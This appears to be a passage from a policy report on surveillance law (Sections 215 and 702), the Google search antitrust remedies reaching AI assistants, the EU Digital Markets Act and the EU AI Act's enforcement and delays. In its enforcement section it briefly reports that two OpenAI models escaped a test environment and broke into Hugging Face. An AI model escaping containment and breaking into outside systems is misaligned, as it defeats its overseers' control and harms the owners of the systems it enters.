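Another federal judge, Richard Leon, had found the programme probably unconstitutional in the same month as Pauley's ruling. In a later report, some members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said they thought *Smith* was a poor guide because in 1979 nobody could combine one person's dialling records with everyone else's to learn more about that person. They accepted that the government had a reasonable argument from *Smith*, at least for the narrower programme that came next. The government's reading of Section 215 was harder to defend, because if a whole collection of records is relevant when one of them might prove useful, the government can demand nearly any large collection.

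### The USA FREEDOM Act and the narrower programme

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's decision. It ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and did not decide the constitutional question. It also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the secret interpretation of the law, since many members of Congress and the public had been unaware of it. The court did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

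The section expired on 1 June, and the USA FREEDOM Act revived it in a different form the next day. Bulk collection ended that November. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a FISA court order based on a specific suspect number or similar term to get them. The government could follow contacts for two steps instead of three. The Act also required officials to publish the court's important rulings where possible and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government.

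The smaller programme still collected many records. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates. The 2018 records came from 14 court orders and covered more than 19 million telephone numbers, about 1.4 million per order. In the example where each person has 40 contacts, two steps from one seed would reach only 1,600 people. An order could reach far more because it could cover more than one number, and because some numbers, such as those of businesses and automated callers, are in contact with thousands of others. Estimates based on a typical person's contacts therefore greatly understate what even a narrow rule allows.

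The programme ran for three years and cost over $100 million. The board reported in 2020 that only two of the NSA's reports based on the programme had given the FBI new information. The FBI looked into one and dropped it, and the other led to an investigation. The records also contained errors that came back each time the NSA tried to fix them. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had received since 2015 because the companies had sent data it had no right to hold. It shut the programme down early in 2019. The House passed a renewal bill a few days before the legal authority expired in March 2020. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text.

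The end of the programme is only weak evidence that governments can give up an entrenched power, because the programme had produced so little that hardly anyone depended on it.

### When a sunset clause works

Congress gave Section 215 a sunset clause in 2001, so the power would expire on a set date unless legislators renewed it. A sunset clause requires the people who want to keep a power to assemble a majority, a burden that usually falls on the people who want to limit it. Congress later added a sunset clause to Section 702 of FISA, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad.

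| Year | Power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Section 215 | Renewed after months of argument, with the word "relevant" added |
| 2010 and 2011 | Section 215 | Renewed unchanged |
| 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed unchanged for five years |
| 2015 | Section 215 | Expired, then renewed without bulk collection |
| 2018 | Section 702 | Renewed for six years with small changes |
| 2020 | Section 215 | Expired |
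| 2024 | Section 702 | Renewed for two years with many changes |
| 2026 | Section 702 | Expired |

The renewals of 2010 to 2012 were fairly routine, partly because most people did not know what Congress was renewing. The 2015 deadline forced a decision because Snowden, the oversight board and the appeals court had by then made the programme public. But publicity was not always enough, as Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 with few changes even though Snowden had exposed surveillance under that law too. In 2024 an amendment to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

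### The fight over Section 702 in 2026

When Congress wrote FISA in 1978, it excluded foreigners outside the United States from the law. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) explains that by 2008 many of them were using American email and internet companies. Section 702 therefore let the government obtain their communications from those companies under general rules that the FISA court approved once a year, without a separate court order for each person.

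*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. The NSA also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with these targets, and the FBI may search for those messages without a warrant. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 but only 7,413 in 2025, under tighter rules that Congress passed in 2024. Supporters argue that these rules are working and that the country relies on the programme. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it. The programme is therefore much more valuable to the government than call records were, and much harder to give up. Critics want a judge to approve searches for Americans, and in February 2025 a federal district court became the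 first to require a warrant for some of them.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The White House wanted an 18-month renewal without reforms, but Congress extended the section only to 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, with 42 Democrats in favour. The Senate did not pass it, and Congress extended the section again, to 12 June.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally who ran a housing finance agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support then collapsed. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June. On 11 June the House rejected a further extension by 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans and 199 Democrats voting against it. McKinnon (2026) notes in *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives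 Demand Privacy Reforms* that the two groups had very different reasons. The Republicans wanted protections against searches of Americans. Many of the Democrats had supported the power before but now objected to who would control it.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress created it, but the surveillance continued. The FISA court had approved a year of collection on 17 March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they run out, so the effective deadline is 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, points out that the court enforced a similar rule in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply after an earlier law lapsed. After 17 March 2027, officials would generally need an individual order for each target, which they could hardly obtain for 350,000 people.

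The extra nine months reduce both the danger of a sudden gap in intelligence and the pressure to compromise. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft an executive order that could, if necessary, fill the gap without Congress. The surveillance could then rest on the president's authority alone, as call-record collection did before 2006.

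The dispute was again partly about secret law. Wyden said the March ruling had found major compliance problems affecting Americans' constitutional rights, and the Justice Department was appealing because the ruling blocked some of its tools for analysing messages, according to CyberScoop. Senior senators from both parties asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days. The ruling was still secret in early December, so the public could not judge whether the 2024 reforms had worked.

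By 4 December 2026 Congress had still not renewed Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if supporters waited. Congress had already used a defence bill to extend the section in December 2023. A sunset clause sets a deadline for renewal, but party leaders can avoid a separate vote by putting the renewal in a bill that few members are willing to defeat.

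## The Google search case and its reach into AI

Section 702's expiry date forced Congress to decide whether to keep it, but American antitrust law sets no such deadline for a powerful company. Google could keep its hold on internet search until the government proved that it had broken the law, which took until August 2024. Google had handled about 80% or more of American searches since 2009. The court's remedy came very late for search, but it also covers AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which reached the public only in late 2022.

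### How searches turn into power

A search engine copies web pages into an index, finds the ones that match a query and ranks them. It also records what people type, which results they click and whether they come straight back to try another. These records show which pages answered the question, so the search engine can rank those pages higher for the next person. They also help it interpret misspelled queries and choose which new pages to copy.

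Better results then bring in more users and more data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the trial court's findings that advertising strengthens this loop in search. More users see more advertisements, and the company spends the extra revenue on improving its search engine and buying more users. The loop also runs in reverse, because a search engine with few users can't improve enough to attract more.

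The data is especially valuable for rare queries. If Americans typed an obscure question 100 times a month, then at 2020 market shares Google would see it 89 times and Microsoft's Bing six times, so Google would learn much sooner which page people prefer. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data. Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much, about sixteen times as long.

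A rival could break into this loop if enough people tried it. But most people search from a box that is already on their phone or in their browser, and they rarely change the search engine behind it. Google therefore paid to be the default. From 2005 it gave Apple a share of its advertising revenue for making Google the only default in Safari, Apple's browser. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the right to choose other search engines without losing the money, and Google refused. Makers of Android phones needed Google's app store, and to get it they had to install Google's search box and its Chrome browser. Google also paid phone makers and mobile carriers under contracts that banned them from preinstalling rival search engines.

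| What the court found | Figure |
|---|---|
| Google's share of US searches in 2009 | 80% |
| Google's share in 2020 | 89% (nearly 95% on mobile devices) |
| Bing's share in 2020 | 6% (1.3% on mobile devices) |
| US searches made through defaults that the contracts covered | About 50% |
| US searches made in copies of Chrome that users had downloaded | About 20% |
| Google's payments to distributors in 2021 | $26.3 billion |
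| Google's payment to Apple in 2022 | About $20 billion |

The payments also discouraged a potential competitor. Apple had the means to launch its own search engine, but doing so would have risked about $20 billion a year. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built a search engine that could answer 60% of queries by itself. Without access to the main defaults, it struggled to find users, and it closed within four years.

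The data loop may be weaker than this account suggests. A study led by the economist Hunt Allcott, which the court discussed, estimated that if Bing had Google's data on rare queries, the share of Bing users who clicked on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share would change by only about 1%. The gain could be larger on phones, because the study covered desktop computers, where Bing's results were already close to Google's in quality. Smaller search engines could also gain more, since the first records usually improve results the most. Still, the estimate suggests that Google's lead in data was not enough by itself to keep rivals out, and that its control of defaults mattered a great deal.

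### From the complaint to the appeals

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states led by Colorado brought a second suit. After a ten-week trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained two monopolies, in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Mehta held a hearing on remedies in spring 2025, issued his decision on 2 September and entered the final judgment on 5 December.

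Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal in February. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides later asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as soon as 9 December. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the government filed its final brief.

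Google mainly argues that it won by being better. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company writes that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best results and earned them the most money. Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine. But the contracts shut rivals out for years at a time, which kept them from getting the searches they needed to catch up. Google's argument explains why Apple would choose Google in a given year, but not why Google had to insist on being the only default.

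### What Mehta ordered and refused

| Proposed measure | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered, including for AI products | Exclusive contracts had closed the main route to users |
| Sharing search data with rivals | Ordered in part | Google had gained some of its lead in data unlawfully |
| Supplying rivals with search results and text advertisements | Ordered for five years | Rivals need time to build their own systems |
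| Sale of Chrome | Refused | The link between the violation and Google's dominance was not strong enough |
| Possible sale of Android after five years | Refused | No evidence that a sale was feasible or would help |
| Ban on paying for defaults | Refused for now | Risk of harm to phone makers, browsers and consumers |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused | Little evidence that they increase competition |

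Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to offer rivals' products and to change the default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its index, and some of its data on how people search. A competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year. That limit falls each year so that the competitor has to build its own search engine instead of reselling Google's. The judgment lasts six years, and a committee of technical experts helps enforce it.

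The government wanted Google to sell Chrome because the browser sends so many searches to Google. Mehta refused mainly because appeals courts require strong proof that illegal conduct created a company's dominance before a judge breaks it up. Google's investment and good search results had also contributed to its dominance. Chrome relies on Google for security, data storage and many other functions, and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States. AT&T's local telephone companies were much easier to separate because they were already distinct businesses with their own territories. The government's own expert expected a sale to move only 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. Federal agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

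Whether to ban the payments was a harder question. If Google could not pay, Apple would probably keep it as the default, and Google would save billions of dollars. Other distributors might switch to a worse search engine for less money. Mozilla feared that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Allcott's study also found that making Bing the default would significantly reduce Google's market share but leave many people with a search engine they liked less.

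Mehta acknowledged that distributors would tend to stay with Google as long as it could pay the most, and offered to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. The government is appealing only his decision not to impose that ban. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that a court must first ensure that its remedy will restore competition, and may consider harm to third parties only when choosing between remedies that would work. The objection is serious because Mehta never decided whether the remedy could work without a ban. He reasoned that AI companies had raised enough money to compete with Google for defaults, which no search start-up had been able to do.

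### Late for search, early for AI assistants

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta concluded that Google might use its power over search to dominate AI assistants too, and included them in the judgment.

Search data matters to an AI assistant because a model's training stops at a certain date. To answer a question about yesterday's news or today's prices, the assistant has to look up web pages, a process called grounding that requires a good search index. Google supplied search results to Meta for this purpose but turned down a similar request from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under the judgment, OpenAI could qualify for Google's data if it meets security standards and shows each year that it still plans to compete.

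In its December opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited the AI provisions to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The government's broader definition would have covered any product that used generative AI, including photo and email software. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that even the narrower version covers markets the court never examined at trial. Judge Mehta relied on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which the courts extended a remedy to newer products that could threaten the same monopoly. Without that power, a remedy that took five years to obtain would often apply only to products people were about to abandon.

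Google was still weak in AI assistants when the court acted. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The judgment therefore restricts Google before it has become entrenched in this market, as the 1956 decree restricted AT&T before it was entrenched in computers. Unlike AT&T, Google may stay in the business, build any assistant and pay to have it installed. The new limit on its contracts therefore restricts Google much less than the decree restricted AT&T, but it also protects rivals less.

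The clearest effect so far is on Google's contracts, and some of the changes came before the ruling. Google rewrote its agreements to let partners choose different search engines for different devices. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, it also told three Android partners they could install and promote rival AI assistants. Motorola agreed to put an app from Perplexity, an AI search company, on its new phones, though not on the home screen.

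The data sharing has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Mehta limited Google's access to the data of rivals seeking its search data, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in the autumn Google complained that the government's plans for carrying out the judgment went beyond the court's order. Even without these disputes, rivals would need time to turn the data into better products, so it is too early to judge this part of the remedy by market shares.

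### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union changed its approach during a slow case of its own. In 2010 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024. The Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, sets duties for very large platforms without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first.

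The Act calls these companies "gatekeepers" and identifies them mainly by size. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission named Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023, and later added Booking. The first six had to comply from March 2024. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services more favourably than rivals', and they need people's consent to combine their data across services. Google must also share its data on queries and clicks with other search engines on fair terms.

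That last duty raises a privacy problem, as does the American remedy. Rivals most need data on rare queries, but these are also the most likely to reveal who typed them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records without names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. The Act requires Google to anonymise the data, and the search engine DuckDuckGo complained that Google's method left out about 99% of queries. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether AI chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

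The Commission issued its first fines under the Act in April 2025, thirteen months after the duties took effect. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for a subscription and letting Meta use their combined data for advertising. Both companies challenged the decisions. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide sales, and both fines were far below 1%.

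Some critics therefore consider the enforcement too timid. Apple, by contrast, asked the EU in 2025 to repeal the Act, arguing that it weakens security and delays new features in Europe. The American government objects that the Act mostly burdens American companies. Hotels and airlines have complained that Google's changes to its search results sent their customers to booking sites instead. This complaint is awkward for the Commission because the Act is meant to protect such businesses from gatekeepers.

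The Act removes the need to spend years proving an abuse, but it still constrains companies late, because its duties apply only once they are very large. Its list of core services includes virtual assistants, though the Commission did not name any in its first decisions.

### Personal agents as the next gateway

Since mid-2026 the leading AI companies have released personal agents, assistants that can shop, make bookings and send messages for their users. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) argues that one or a few of these agents could replace the dozens of apps and websites people now use. The company behind a dominant agent could charge sellers high commissions, favour its advertisers, or set each person's price based on what it knows about them. It could have more power than a search engine company, because a search engine ranks the options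 but leaves the choice to the user.

Large companies have an advantage because they can connect an agent to services people already use. Colville lists 29 Google products that link to Google's assistant and 18 Microsoft products that link to Microsoft's. The judgment against Google restricts its contracts with other companies but does not prevent such links, because Mehta refused to forbid Google from favouring its own products.

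Data could strengthen the advantage. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, notes that dominance is more likely when a product learns both from all its users together and from each one individually. A personal agent can learn from millions of people how to deal with an airline's website, and from one person that she never takes early flights. The shared learning makes the largest agent better for everyone, and its knowledge of her preferences makes it inconvenient for her to switch. Colville and Radsch both draw on work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but Radsch also reports the opposing view that data advantages may fade if people use several services at once or if rivals can find substitutes for the data.

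Competition from AI has already put some pressure on search. Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, testified in 2025 that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years and that AI apps were the likely cause. Apple had a large financial interest in persuading the court that Google faced competition and could be allowed to keep paying Apple. Google's total searches in the United States had grown by 1.5% to 2% since it added AI summaries to its results. In September 2025 Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from Google, although AI companies had become a real threat.

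Even if AI weakens Google, a new gateway may still emerge. ChatGPT's 85% share in 2024 was almost as large as Google's share of search. Many companies were then competing to build the best models, and users could switch between chatbots easily because a chatbot held little of their data. An agent that manages someone's email, payments and calendar is harder to leave.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) recommends acting before such dependence develops, partly by letting people move their data and by making AI services work together. These measures would probably cost less now than after businesses have built their systems around one agent. But regulators would have to choose standards for a product that is only months old, and they might choose badly. If they wait and a company other than Google becomes dominant, the American government would probably have to start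 a new antitrust case, because the judgment's restrictions apply only to Google.

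## The EU AI Act as an early constraint

Regulators who act early may choose the wrong rules. The European Union took that risk in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed a law covering AI in general, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. General-purpose models then spread, so legislators had to revise the proposal before passing it in 2024. In 2026 they postponed much of the resulting AI Act because governments and standards bodies were not ready to apply it.

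### Banned uses, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act mainly regulates what people use AI for. It bans a few uses and attaches duties to others that it classes as high-risk. For some systems, such as chatbots, it only requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It adds no requirements for most other systems, such as spam filters.

Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes hiring, school admissions, credit decisions, welfare benefits, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as assigning competent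 staff to oversee it.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. Every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of society-wide harm, its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. As Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, the Commission alone enforces this chapter, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on uses.

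### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which classified each system by its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose. If a small firm had adapted such a model to rank job applicants, the firm would have had to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen. The developer that could have checked the data would have had no duties, because it had not built a hiring tool.

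ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the proposed Act. It included a short part on general-purpose systems but left the Commission to set the requirements for them later. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties directly on model developers. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. On 9 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules, and the Act had been published in the EU's Official Journal by July 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online.

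The 2021 proposal was therefore an early rule that fit only part of the problem. The mistake was easy to correct only because the EU legislates slowly and the text was still under negotiation. The rules on uses of AI needed less correction. By 2021 researchers had documented biased hiring software and mistaken arrests based on face recognition, so legislators had evidence to work from in those areas.

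### The training compute threshold

Legislators needed a way to identify the riskiest general-purpose models without knowing how people would use them. They chose training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk.

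For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

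The threshold for extra duties is the closest the Act comes to a capacity limit. It does not stop anyone from training a model of any size, but the duties depend on what a company has built, whatever its purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model for these duties, using criteria reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), such as the number of parameters and the quality of the training data.

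A developer can measure a model's training compute before anyone knows the model's effects. But compute is a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can change how much danger a given amount indicates within a few years. The Act therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, a rule it issues under a power delegated by the legislators. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either body can revoke the power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal, so the burden falls on those who want to end it, unlike with a sunset clause.

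This makes the threshold fairly easy to correct, in Collingridge's sense, but the Commission still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) called the threshold outdated and wanted it raised, which would free some models from the extra duties. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses it. That seems a modest problem, since few others can afford to train such a model, and anyone who does must budget for the computing. At the end of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

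### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. The Act bans AI systems for this if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban covers scores based on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics" (quoted in *Risk classification*). The 2021 proposal applied only to public authorities, while the final ban also applies to companies.

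For example, a city may not use an AI score to move a family down the housing list because the parents returned library books late. A bank may usually score applicants on how they repaid earlier loans, because the data and the decision both concern credit, but it has to meet the high-risk duties. SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken* treats private credit scoring as a boundary case for this reason. If the bank also marked applicants down for their social media friends, the scoring might be prohibited.

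The ban resembles purpose limitation, but it depends on how people are treated and not only on how their data moves. A welfare office can still use relevant data to look for fraud, but it cannot punish people for unrelated conduct. The ban's weakness is that someone has to connect the treatment with the score, and a family low on a housing list may never learn why it is there. The ban also leaves the underlying records in place. Data protection law limits how officials may combine them, but a later government that repealed both the ban and those limits would not have to collect the records from scratch.

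### Live face recognition by police

Real-time remote biometric identification usually means comparing the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of faces the police are looking for. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban it completely in public places. The member governments wanted exceptions, and the final Act bans its use by police except for three purposes:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of certain serious crimes
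- an attempt to stop a terrorist attack or another specific, serious danger to people's lives or safety
- the search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass a law that allows these uses. The police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each one. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data.

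The Act bans both the sale and the use of social scoring systems, but it bans only the use of live face recognition. Companies may therefore sell the equipment and police may install it. In practice, police have to install it to use the exceptions to the ban, because finding an abducted child within hours requires cameras and software that are already in place. The system must also scan everyone who passes to find one face. A city that lawfully uses the technology twice a year has the same equipment as one that uses it every day, and the difference lies in the law and the people who apply it.

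A capacity limit would protect better against a government that ignores judges or changes the law. It would also rule out the search for the child, which is a real drawback, so it is easy to see why the governments would not accept it. The approval rule offers some protection in the meantime. It is stronger in one respect than the FISA court's supervision of phone records, because police must seek approval for a particular search instead of a whole programme. But the Act classes searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk rather than prohibited, so police can identify people at a demonstration the next day under looser conditions.

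None of these rules applies to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited room to regulate these uses. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a system that the police share with an intelligence service remains under the Act when the police use it. But a law that limits power according to its purpose depends on someone checking that purpose, and outsiders can seldom do that for an intelligence service.

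In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if it sells a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add that the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The bans therefore go further than punishing people who misuse a system, because companies must build in safeguards, but they do not prohibit the underlying capability.

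### The Digital Omnibus

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but preparations were far behind. Providers were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that translate a requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. National governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries.

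On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft package of changes to EU digital law did not delay the AI rules. Nine days later, the Commission proposed a delay. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate tools to comply, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* (2026). The Parliament and the Council replaced this condition with fixed dates. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

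| Rules | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
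| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on child abuse material and intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The missing standards are a strong argument for delay. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and could have been fined for guessing wrong. Small companies, unlike large ones, often can't afford lawyers to do this. Some products also need a certificate from an approved assessor, and a country without the right authority can't approve any assessors. Applying the rules on schedule might therefore have kept safe products off the market without doing much to stop unsafe ones.

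The other reason was competitiveness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the package as a response to a report by former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi on Europe's weak economic performance. The Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029. A general target like this is a poor reason to postpone a particular safety rule, because it covers only the rule's administrative burden and not the harm the rule prevents. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

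The main argument against delaying the rules is that companies and public bodies will keep installing these systems in the meantime. This is more serious because the Act exempts older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The amended law clarifies that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in November 2027 and still sell the same version to new employers in 2030 without meeting the duties. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but it still gives companies a reason to avoid improving them. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities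 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Raposo, who finds the Act too burdensome, makes a different objection. She argues that the EU changed the dates but left the difficult parts of the law as they were, including standards meant to work equally well in hospitals, schools and police stations. In her view, this only prolongs companies' uncertainty. Her prediction has held up so far, since by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

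### Enforcement by late 2026

The rules on uses of AI, planned since 2021, have fallen behind schedule, while the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, have kept to their timetable. This is probably because the newer rules need much less administrative setup. They apply to a small number of companies and have a single enforcer. Companies can also follow a code of practice instead of harmonised standards, which the Commission has not requested for these models.

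Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict sales and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its whole evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

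The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to the European Council, in which several research and campaign groups urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations and, if necessary, fines follow these requests. The groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. After four months, it is too early to call this enforcement weak. The Act at least gives the Commission a legal right to answers, which it did not have when the technology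 was new.

### Flexibility or retreat

A law written before its effects are known should be easy to change, so postponement alone does not show that the Act has failed. The EU kept the original bans and added new ones. It left the compute threshold unchanged and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems built by companies that also make the underlying models. Industry pressure probably does not fully explain the postponement, because the rules for general-purpose models, which the richest companies have to follow, would have been an obvious target.

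But the delay was broader than the missing standards justified. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell its workers that it is using a high-risk system on them, or to put a competent person in charge of it, yet legislators postponed these duties along with the rest. They could have let the simple duties begin in 2026 and delayed only those that depended on standards or assessors. This would have been harder to negotiate in the time they had, and national authorities would have struggled to enforce it. But it would have given regulators some experience of the law before the more expensive duties arrived.

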